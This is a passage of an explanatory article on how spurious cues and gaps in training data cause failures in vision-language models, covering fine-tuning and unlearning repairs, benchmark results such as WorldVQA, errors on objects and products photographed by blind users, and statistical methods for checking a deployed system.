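Qu and Xie obtained a narrower improvement with CLIP. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet photographs with small cut-outs of other objects pasted in, like the images in their test. This took seven hours on four GPUs. On new pasted images, the accuracy gap between high-PMI and low-PMI pairs fell from 10 points to 1. But on pictures generated as whole scenes, PMI affected accuracy almost as much as it did after fine-tuning on unedited photographs.

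The 10-point gap was measured on CLIP before any fine-tuning, so ordinary training on ImageNet may explain part of the drop to 1 point. The comparison on generated scenes is fairer because both models were trained on ImageNet, but only one was also trained on images with pasted objects.

The two experiments suggest that a correction carries over to new images that share whatever the fine-tuning examples had in common. In SpuriVerse, the tempting option was always wrong, in both the real photographs and the generated ones. In Qu and Xie's images, a small cut-out at a random spot never mattered. Learning to ignore cut-outs does little to help a model handle a muffin that is part of the scene. Good results on held-out examples made by the same procedure are therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped using a cue.

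Training on edited images can also harm a model if the edits damage what the label describes. Alavi placed birds on land or water and added a watermark as a second cue. Training on pictures with randomised backgrounds gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.4%. This accuracy fell to 63.4% when 5% of the edits also replaced the bird with one from the other class but kept the old label.

A simplified model in the paper shows why so few errors matter. It assumes that the bird always matches the label and the watermark matches it in 90% of pictures. Once more than 10% of the edits contain the wrong bird, the watermark predicts the label better than the bird does, and the classifier learns to rely on it. Alavi's data had far fewer waterbirds than landbirds, which lowers the limit to about 3%. Randomising the watermark as well as the background raises the limit to about 21%, because no misleading cue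 remains for the classifier to learn.

Editors can also fail in the opposite way, by leaving the cue in place. In Alavi's tests with automatically generated edits, only 14 to 43% of the accepted edits changed the true background. Worst-group accuracy on the standard Waterbirds set was 80.0% with these edits and 94.0% with exact ones. Checking a sample of edits by eye before training takes little effort and can catch this problem.

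### Unlearning a cue

Machine unlearning is meant to remove something specific from a trained model. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models*, from August 2026, applies it to spurious cues, using a method called PURGE. The most successful version of PURGE divides the training images for a question such as "Is there a boat in the image?" into a retain set of boats without water and a forget set of water without boats.

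Training raises the probability of "yes" on the retain set and lowers it on the forget set. The best of the three losses tested was

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\ln P(\text{yes})+\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\ln\left(1+r^{\beta}\right),\qquad r=\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P_0(\text{yes})}$$

where $P_0$ is the probability under the original model and $\beta$ is 0.1. The simplest alternative, gradient ascent, pushes the logarithm of the unwanted probability down with constant force, however low it already is, and can damage the model. Here the force is $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. It starts at 1, falls to 0.77 when the probability of "yes" is a hundredth of its original value, and continues to weaken.

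The researchers used about 16,000 examples from COCO for each model. Sorting the photographs took 17 hours on two graphics processors. In all three models, they trained small additions to the language model and left the image encoder unchanged. In two of them, they also trained the connector.

| | LLaVA-1.6 7B | Qwen3-VL 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 32.0% → 60.1% | 46.3% → 62.8% | 47.5% → 59.2% |
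| Average accuracy | 54.4% → 77.5% | 62.7% → 82.9% | 59.8% → 77.2% |
| Captions that mention an absent object | 41.2% → 11.3% | 32.4% → 9.6% | 36.2% → 20.7% |

Worst-group accuracy improved a lot but is still only about 10 points above guessing on these yes-or-no questions. The captions don't seem to have improved by leaving more out, since the share of real objects that LLaVA's captions mentioned on AMBER, another test of invented objects, rose from 61.0% to 74.1%.

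The size of the gains is uncertain, partly because the scores for the unmodified models are inconsistent. Before unlearning, LLaVA answered 48.6% of a sample of 4,000 AMBER questions correctly, but had an F1 score of 87.0 on the full set. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of positive cases it finds. With 48.6% of answers correct, F1 can't exceed about 65, so either the sample was much harder than the full set or the scoring differed. Unlearning added 33 points to the score on the sample and 6 to the score on the full set. The main results also come from single runs, although three runs with half as much data gave similar scores to one another.

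Fewer than 1% of LLaVA's answers changed from right to wrong on each of three tests. All three measure invented objects or reliance on cues, so they would probably miss a loss in other abilities, such as reading text.

The name "unlearning" may overstate what the method does. When the only answers are "yes" and "no", making "yes" less likely is the same as teaching "no", so the method is close to fine-tuning on counterexamples. The paper's results for CLIP on Waterbirds suggest that the choice of images matters most. Worst-group accuracy rose from 44.9% to 77.1% after ordinary fine-tuning on data derived from Waterbirds, and to 79.6% after unlearning. Average accuracy differed more, at 81.3% after fine-tuning and 90.9% after unlearning. In the generative models, any association stored in the frozen image encoder remains, and the language model has learned to respond to it differently.

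Another version of PURGE removes objects from photographs. An independent detector still found the removed object in about 20% of the edited images, although the researchers found no faults in the 10% of the data they checked by hand. Either they missed some remnants of the objects, or the detector inferred the objects from their surroundings. A detector used to check for spurious cues may therefore rely on the same cues.

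### Checking the repair

Correcting one cue can make a model more dependent on another, as Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found with UrbanCars and ImageNet. Alavi shows how accuracy can fall even if the remaining cues keep exactly the same weight. In a simple linear model, the evidence for the right answer is a sum:

$$M=s_{\text{shape}}+\sum_{\text{helpful cues}}s_j-\sum_{\text{misleading cues}}s_j$$

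Here $s_j$ is the weight of cue $j$, and the answer is right when $M$ is above zero. A perfect correction sets the weight of one cue to zero. Suppose the farm's monitoring system gives the animal's shape a weight of 2, the background 1.5 and a saddle 3, because most saddled animals in its training data were camels.

| Picture of a cow | Before | After removing the background cue |
|---|---|---|
| On grass, no saddle | 6.5 | 5 |
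| On sand, no saddle | 3.5 | 5 |
| On grass, with a saddle | 0.5 | −1 |
| On sand, with a saddle | −2.5 | −1 |

The lowest score improves from −2.5 to −1, but the system now mistakes a saddled cow on grass for a camel because the grass no longer outweighs the saddle. A test that varied only the background would not reveal this error.

Correcting for one misleading cue also lowered accuracy on another with Alavi's bird pictures. Randomising the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. This drop was much larger on pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial cues. Correcting for four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading.

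A tester should therefore compare the model before and after the repair on every combination of the known cues, which means four combinations for two cues and sixteen for four. Recording the model's scores as well as its answers also helps. With eight overlapping cues, changing one seldom altered an answer because the others outweighed it. A test that counted changed answers found no cue in three of five runs, while one that measured changes in the model's score found all eight.

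For the farm, the first check would use backgrounds absent from the repair data, such as snow or a car park. The second would use unedited photographs from another camera, in case the model has only learned to recognise signs of editing. Ordinary pictures of cattle on grass would show how much accuracy the model lost on familiar scenes, and a general test of questions about images would show whether other abilities suffered. Anyone who tries several prompts or training runs should choose between them using images kept separate from these tests.

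If the model relies more on the saddle after the repair, both cues need to be corrected together. Li and colleagues proposed Last Layer Ensemble for this, which aims to reduce reliance on several cues without increasing reliance on others. When Alavi randomised the background and the watermark at the same time, accuracy was at least 98.2% in every group.

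## Failures in commercial systems and in use

Most people who encounter these failures are using a phone app or a paid service and can observe only its answers. The evidence that training data caused a particular failure therefore varies widely in strength. In the table, "measured" means that researchers counted the concept in a corpus the model trained on, or changed the corpus and trained again. "Inferred" means that the errors fit the pattern expected from a gap in the training data or a spurious cue. "Supposed" means that someone has proposed the training data as the cause without testing it against other explanations.

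| Failure | Systems | Evidence on the cause | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia misjudged at another hospital | Research networks | Changing the training proportions changed the errors | Measured |
| Household goods in poor homes misidentified | Research models | Worldwide training data narrowed the gap | Measured |
| Guide canes and Braille devices not recognised | CLIP | The objects are rare in public training captions | Measured |
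| The same objects drawn wrongly | DALL-E 2 | It was built with CLIP, but its own data is private | Inferred |
| Rare species and artefacts not named | Commercial assistants | Harder items are rarer in a public word list | Inferred |
| Recent people and events not recognised | 15 multimodal models | Training on the missing facts improved recall | Inferred |
| Blurred or rotated packages misread | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and others | A hypothesis about sharp training images | Supposed |
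| Wrong answers about labels and doses | GPT-4o in an app for blind people | Nobody traced the errors | None |

The first two rows list the retraining experiments by Zech and colleagues and by Pouget and colleagues described earlier. They offer the best evidence, but neither team tested a product.

### Things that assistants can't name

*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao et al., 2026) tests whether models can name what a picture shows. It has 3,500 questions in nine categories, such as "What bird is in the picture?" for a photograph of a chestnut shortwing. An answer must be as specific as the reference answer, so "dog" is wrong for a Bichon Frise. The questions involve no reading or arithmetic. The team discarded images that closely matched ones in LAION or Common Crawl and took new ones from video screenshots.

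In the results published in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led with 47.4% of answers correct. The table gives F-scores, which combine accuracy over all questions with accuracy over the questions a model chose to answer. For models that rarely decline to answer, the F-score is almost the same as accuracy over all questions.

| Model (February 2026) | Overall | Nature | Culture | Brands | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
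| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.5 | 45.1 | 47.2 | 52.4 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.8 | 40.6 | 43.0 | 52.6 | 64.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.5 | 32.5 | 34.1 | 47.6 | 54.9 |
| Seed-1.5-vision-pro | 35.2 | 41.4 | 33.4 | 32.3 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.7 | 24.3 | 26.7 | 39.1 | 40.8 |

The scores are low partly because of how the questions were selected. The team gave the candidate questions to five leading models, dropped those that all five answered correctly, and kept only some of the other easy ones. Questions that none of the five had answered correctly make up 28% of the final test, and those that only one or two had answered correctly make up another 41%. If the five models repeated their answers, this mix alone would put their average score between 27% and 41%, regardless of how much they can recognize. The scores are useful for comparing models and categories, but not for estimating how often an assistant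 fails on a user's photographs.

All of these models have newer successors. In July, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reported scores of 56.7 for Claude Fable 5, 51.0 for Kimi K3, 41.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 39.1 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 38.5 for GPT-5.5. Moonshot AI makes both the Kimi models and the test. It used a version of the test called ForceAnswer, which presumably doesn't let a model decline. Forcing answers can't explain much of the rise in OpenAI's scores, because GPT-5.2 had declined only 5.4% of the questions in February and would have gained less than 2 points by answering those as accurately as the rest.

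Other published scores are harder to compare. LLM Reference's *WorldVQA* (2026), a list compiled from companies' own announcements, has a top score of 58.1, from May. The same entry gives about 56 for Kimi K2.6, which is 5 points more than Moonshot AI reports for the later K3. In another entry, the model could use tools. Differences of a few points between these scores may come from different versions of the test.

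Zhou and colleagues describe nature and culture as significant weaknesses and suggest that models do better on brands and sports because these appear so often on the web. The pattern is clear for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 but weaker for Gemini 3 Pro, whose culture score is almost the same as its overall score and whose lowest score is on geography. Nature is Seed-1.5-vision-pro's second-best category and brands its worst. Some categories are also small. Sports has about 140 questions, so its scores have a margin of error of about 8 points. Gemini's 14-point gap between sports and nature is larger than chance would explain, but the 7-point gap between brands and nature may not be.

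The frequency of the answers' names is better evidence that training data is the cause. The team looked up how common each answer is in the vocabulary of MetaCLIP, the public dataset balanced by search terms. Questions that more models answered correctly tended to have more common names as answers. The team concludes that the questions are hard because the models lack knowledge, not because the pictures are unclear. But MetaCLIP is only a substitute for these models' private training data. Rarity is also again hard to separate from visual difficulty, since a chestnut shortwing resembles other small birds, whereas companies design their logos to be distinctive.

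Users get little warning of these errors. When asked to state its confidence, Gemini 3 Pro gave 95% or more in over 85% of cases, although fewer than half its answers were right. All five models in that experiment were overconfident.

*WorldVQA* tests only whether models can name things, while *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) tests what they know about how things look. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57.1% on the latter test without access to other sources, and Qwen3.5-122B scored 54.2%. Average accuracy fell to about 5% when models received the question without the picture, so they can answer few of the questions from text alone. Within the Qwen3.5 and Gemini families, larger models did better.

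### Knowledge that a model has but doesn't reach

A model can fail to recognize something in a picture even when it has learned about it. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave four open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-12B, 1,257 questions about people, places and things identified only by a picture. In 76.3% of the wrong answers, the model had misidentified the subject. When the researchers replaced the picture with the subject's name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly. Naming the subject therefore corrected roughly 65% of all errors.

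One would expect this pattern if the subjects are well covered in text but scarce in image-text pairs, so that the models have learned the facts but not the connection from the picture to the name. A second experiment complicates this explanation. The team selected questions that a model answered correctly in one to seven of eight attempts, so it had evidently learned the connection. They took a chain of reasoning that had led to a wrong answer and inserted a sentence just before the first wrong guess.

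| Inserted sentence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A telling detail, such as the two keys that identify Saint Peter | +13.3 points |
| A general description of the picture | +2.1 points |

Compared with inserting nothing, inserting the telling detail after the wrong guess still added 7.2 points, while inserting the general description there subtracted 0.7.

Another model proposed the details after seeing the correct answer, and the team kept only those from which a language model could name the subject without the picture. These details supply much of the information needed to recognize the subject, so the gain is probably larger than the model would get by looking more carefully on its own.

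The researchers also trained two small Qwen models to look for such details, excluding every subject that appeared in the tests from the training set. Accuracy on *WorldVQA* rose from 17.5% to 19.0% for one model and from 20.5% to 22.3% for the other. Part of that gain came from ordinary training for correct answers, which alone raised accuracy to 18.3% and 21.1%. The improvement is small, and both models still fail to answer about four-fifths of the questions correctly. Missing knowledge is the most likely explanation for many of these failures, although the training was short and the models may be able to recall more.

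Anyone with access to an assistant can apply the same idea with little effort by asking about one photograph eight times in separate conversations. If the correct name turns up once or twice, and it is too specific to be a lucky guess, the model has learned the subject and the problem is in how it retrieves the name. If the name never turns up, a gap in the training data is more plausible.

### Recent events and other languages

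A model can't have learned about an event that happened after its training ended. *Worldwide LiveVQA* uses this to build a test from 234,000 images, collected from news outlets, YouTube videos and academic sites from August to December 2025. Without a search tool, the 15 models tested performed barely better than guessing. Some of the failures must have other causes, because not everything in a news picture is new, but the dates make missing training data a much safer explanation here than for rare birds.

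Training models on the missing information improved recall, but rewording the question or rotating or flipping the image was enough to disrupt the new knowledge. A developer who fills a gap with a few examples of each subject should therefore test with new wordings and altered images as well as the original ones.

Search helped, but mostly in English, where accuracy was nearly double that in other languages. Filters that favour English captions may contribute to such a gap, but the result doesn't establish this, because the assistant's accuracy also depends on what is available on the web in each language and how well the search engine finds it. The retraining experiment on household objects is better evidence of a geographic gap.

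### Objects that blind people own

Apps that describe photographs are among the most demanding uses of multimodal models, because the user often can't check the answer. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP on two collections of images taken by blind and low-vision people. ORBIT contains videos that 67 people made of their own belongings, and VizWiz contains photographs that people sent to an app with questions. On average, the models were 15 percentage points less accurate on these images than on two standard collections of web images when choosing among the same number of possible answers. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for the best version to 22.8 for the worst.

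Part of the gap comes from the objects in the pictures. Researchers compared "disability objects", which assist blind people, with objects everyone uses, such as keys. CLIP had to choose each object's name from a list of 20.

| | Object alone | Object among other things |
|---|---|---|
| Objects only blind people use | 36.5% | 22.6% |
| All disability objects | 41.8% | 25.8% |
| Other objects | 58.9% | 50.9% |

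CLIP was least accurate on Braille note-takers, talking-book players and liquid level indicators. Versions of CLIP trained on more data were more accurate on everything, but the gap between the two kinds of object stayed about the same.

To look for the cause, Massiceti and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-400M, LAION-2B and DataComp-1B, three of the datasets used to train these models. They report that disability objects are 16 to 17 times rarer than other objects in all three. That figure compares averages per search term, and the team used about 15 terms for each kind of disability object but only two for each kind of other object. Most of the extra terms are probably unusual, which lowers the average for disability objects.

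The published totals also allow a comparison per kind of object. The search used 222 terms for disability objects and 312 for other objects, which implies about 15 kinds of disability object and 156 other kinds. LAION-400M mentions disability objects 18,326 times and the others 425,046 times, so the average non-disability object is mentioned only about 2.2 times as often as the average disability object. This ratio is too low, because the search used about 15 terms for each disability object and two for each of the others, so it missed more mentions of the others. The real ratio is probably between 2 and 17.

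Even a 17-fold difference in training pairs would not explain the whole gap in accuracy. In the study of concept frequency described earlier, accuracy rose by 6 to 10.5 points for each tenfold increase in the number of training pairs. At that rate, a 17-fold difference corresponds to a gap of 7 to 13 points, and a twofold difference to 2 or 3. The measured gap is 17 points for objects shown alone and 25 in cluttered scenes. Accuracy may rise faster with frequency for these objects, or other factors may make them harder to recognize, such as the small size and plain appearance of a liquid level indicator.

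Another experiment suggests that names are a large part of the problem. The team gave CLIP five example pictures of each object and had it choose the object whose examples were most similar to a new picture, without using any text. Accuracy on disability objects shown alone rose from 41.8% to 86.2%, and the gap to other objects shrank from 17 points to 2, so the image encoder could evidently tell these objects apart. In cluttered scenes the gap fell only from 25 points to about 15, and using 40 examples instead of five didn't close it. ORBIT's objects are individual belongings, so the examples probably show the same cane or Braille device that appears in the test. This suits an app that learns its owner's belongings, but it is an easier task than recognising canes in general.

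Blind people often describe objects by touch, but CLIP was 7 points less accurate when a prompt gave an object's material ("plastic cup") than when it gave the colour ("yellow mug"). Colours are about four times as common as materials in the captions of the three corpora. This may again explain the difference in accuracy, but nobody has tested it by training a model on captions that mention more materials.

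### Systems built on CLIP

Developers build CLIP into other systems, which can inherit its weaknesses. Massiceti and colleagues examined three such systems, using 20 objects on which CLIP had done especially well or badly. OWL-ViT, which finds a named object in a picture, located six of ten ordinary objects in all nine pictures, but did so for only three of ten disability objects. Its confidence in its correct answers was about five times lower for disability objects, so an app that hides low-confidence results would hide many correct ones. The team also reports disparities in CLIPSeg, which outlines objects.

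OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew ordinary objects correctly in 74 of 80 pictures, but drew objects used by people with disabilities correctly in only 18 of 80. When asked for a guide cane, it drew a walking stick, and when asked for a "Victor Reader Stream", a talking-book player, it drew books and rivers. One would expect a generator that has seen few examples of an object to draw a more common, related object instead.

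A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the 80 pictures in each group show only ten objects. Its cause is less certain. DALL-E 2 learned to generate images from CLIP's image vectors, but it also had its own training set, which OpenAI has not published. A shortage of relevant pictures in either model's training data could produce the walking stick. Image generators have improved greatly since 2023, so a current one may not fail in the same way, but these failures are a reason to test it on the same prompts.

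### Packages, labels and follow-up questions

Blind people's photographs also differ from web images in quality. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) evaluated four models' descriptions of 1,859 VizWiz photographs of household products. A description counted as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety, since a user choosing between two soups needs all three.

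| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good photographs (729) | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Poor photographs (1,130) | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Only blurred (143) | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Only badly framed (250) | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Only rotated (55) | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Several faults (670) | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

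All the photographs were taken by blind people, so the comparison isolates the effect of picture quality fairly well. The errors are unlikely to be explained by the products being rare. None of the models recognised a can of Sprite Zero when part of the name was outside the frame, even though pictures of Sprite are common on the web.

Garg and colleagues suggest that the models trained on sharp images and never learned to handle blurred ones. That is plausible, but blur and bad framing also remove information that training can't restore. The team kept only photographs that most crowdworkers could caption, which excludes the unrecognizable ones. However, the researchers sometimes searched online for a product before deciding on the correct answer, so the table doesn't show how well a sighted person would do with the photograph alone.

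Rotation is a better test of the hypothesis because turning a picture removes nothing from it. Molmo's accuracy still fell from 86.8% to 34.5%, and that loss must come from the model's training data or design. Molmo's developers have published training data, so someone could check how often it contains a package lying on its side, then retrain the model with some of the images rotated. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 9 points, which is barely outside the margin of error for 55 photographs.

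Errors in such descriptions can harm the people who rely on them. The same team surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users, and 39 said they would mostly or always use AI alone to read a medication label. More than half rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person. One respondent's app had described canned pears as peaches, to which her husband is severely allergic.

In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied everyday use more directly. They built a GPT-4o app that works like Microsoft's Seeing AI, and 20 blind and low-vision people used it for two weeks in late 2024. The participants took photographs on 551 occasions. The app first gave a one-sentence description, then answered questions.

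Of the app's descriptions, 91.8% contained no invented detail. The app did much worse at answering questions, getting 22.2% wrong and declining to answer another 10.8%. Its answers about text and graphics contained something false 34.6% of the time, often a plausible detail such as a dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

A one-sentence description can leave out uncertain details, but a question such as "What is the dose?" requires a specific answer. Testing only the descriptions would have missed that more than a fifth of the app's answers were wrong. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues did not determine what caused the errors, which could include small print, poor photographs and how the model behaves in conversation. The study is therefore good evidence of how often such an app fails, but it does not show that the training data is responsible. GPT-4o and the four models in the table above have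 successors, whose error rates with these users may be quite different.

### Checking a system before use

An organisation can check whether a multimodal system works for its own purpose without first determining what causes the failures. The check has five steps.

1. Sample from the system's own inputs. A farm should use frames from its own cameras, and an app for blind people should use photographs by blind people. The sample should include pictures that users gave up on. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, most people needed two or three photographs to get the information they wanted, and a log of successful attempts would miss the others.
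2. Decide what counts as correct, and have people label the pictures without seeing the system's answers. Garg and colleagues hid which model had written each description and checked that their four coders agreed on a trial set. It helps to record wrong answers and refusals separately, because a wrong dose is more dangerous than no dose.
3. Split the pictures by suspected gap or cue. For the farm, these might be cattle on grass and cattle on sand. For a hospital, they would include the scanner and the department, since networks trained on X-rays could tell almost perfectly which hospital an image came from.
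4. Compare the groups, with a margin of error.
5. If one group does worse, look for other differences between the groups before blaming the suspected cue. The beach pictures may show smaller cows, or all come from one badly placed camera.

Suppose the farm's system recognises 180 of 200 cattle on grass (90%) and 160 of 200 on sand (80%). The margin of error for the difference between two accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, measured on $n_1$ and $n_2$ pictures, is about

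$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{200}+\frac{0.8\times0.2}{200}}\approx0.069$$

The gap is 10 points with a margin of about 7, so the true gap probably lies between 3 and 17 points. That is enough to conclude that sand is harder for the system, but not to say whether the problem is minor or serious. Halving the margin takes four times as many pictures. With 50 pictures in each group, the margin would be 14 points, and a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance.

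The number of pictures should depend on the smallest gap in accuracy that would matter. If the true accuracies are 90% and 80%, a check with about 200 pictures per group has an 80% chance of finding a gap larger than its margin of error. For 90% and 85%, the same chance requires nearly 700 pictures per group.

The formula assumes that the pictures are independent. Frames taken a second apart are nearly the same picture, and photographs by one person share a camera and a way of holding it. If each group has ten frames from each of 20 visits by the herd, and results within a visit have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is multiplied by $1+(10-1)\times0.1=1.9$ and the margin grows from 7 points to nearly 10. Taking one frame from each of 200 visits avoids this increase. In the diary study, one participant contributed five entries and another contributed 62, so a simple average would mostly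 reflect the participants who wrote the most entries.

Testing many groups creates false alarms, so the tester should use new pictures to confirm any unexpected gap before anyone pays to correct it.

Rare groups should also be oversampled. If only 2% of the farm's frames show cattle on sand, a random sample of 400 would contain only about eight of them. The tester should instead draw 200 frames from each group and weight each group's accuracy by its share of the inputs, which gives an overall accuracy of 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 80% = 89.8%.

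### Keeping watch afterwards

Once the system is running, overall accuracy is a poor way to detect a failure in one group. If accuracy on sand fell from 80% to 60%, the farm's overall accuracy would drop only from 89.8% to 89.4%. Checking each group separately is more sensitive and takes few pictures. About 50 new pictures of cattle on sand are just enough to distinguish a 20-point drop from chance, provided the earlier accuracy was measured on as many.

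Users' satisfaction ratings are also an unreliable sign of errors. In the diary study, participants gave one of the two lowest satisfaction scores to only 31 of the 446 entries they rated, about 7%, although more than a fifth of the app's answers were wrong. Low ratings tended to come from people who already had some idea of the right answer. Finding the errors therefore requires comparing a random sample of answers with the pictures, whether or not anybody complained.

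A change in the model calls for a new check, but a customer may not notice the change. Garg and colleagues could name the exact dated version of GPT-4.1 they had tested, but Google offered no such version for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Running the same few hundred labelled pictures through the service at regular intervals will reveal a change in its behaviour. That set has to stay private, because a later model may be trained on it if it reaches the web.

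What people photograph also changes. One question in *WorldVQA* asks for the exact name of an iPhone 17 Pro, which no model could have learned before Apple announced it. A fixed set of old pictures will never reveal such a gap, so the regular check also needs new inputs. New products, camera positions and groups of users are good reasons to draw the sample again.
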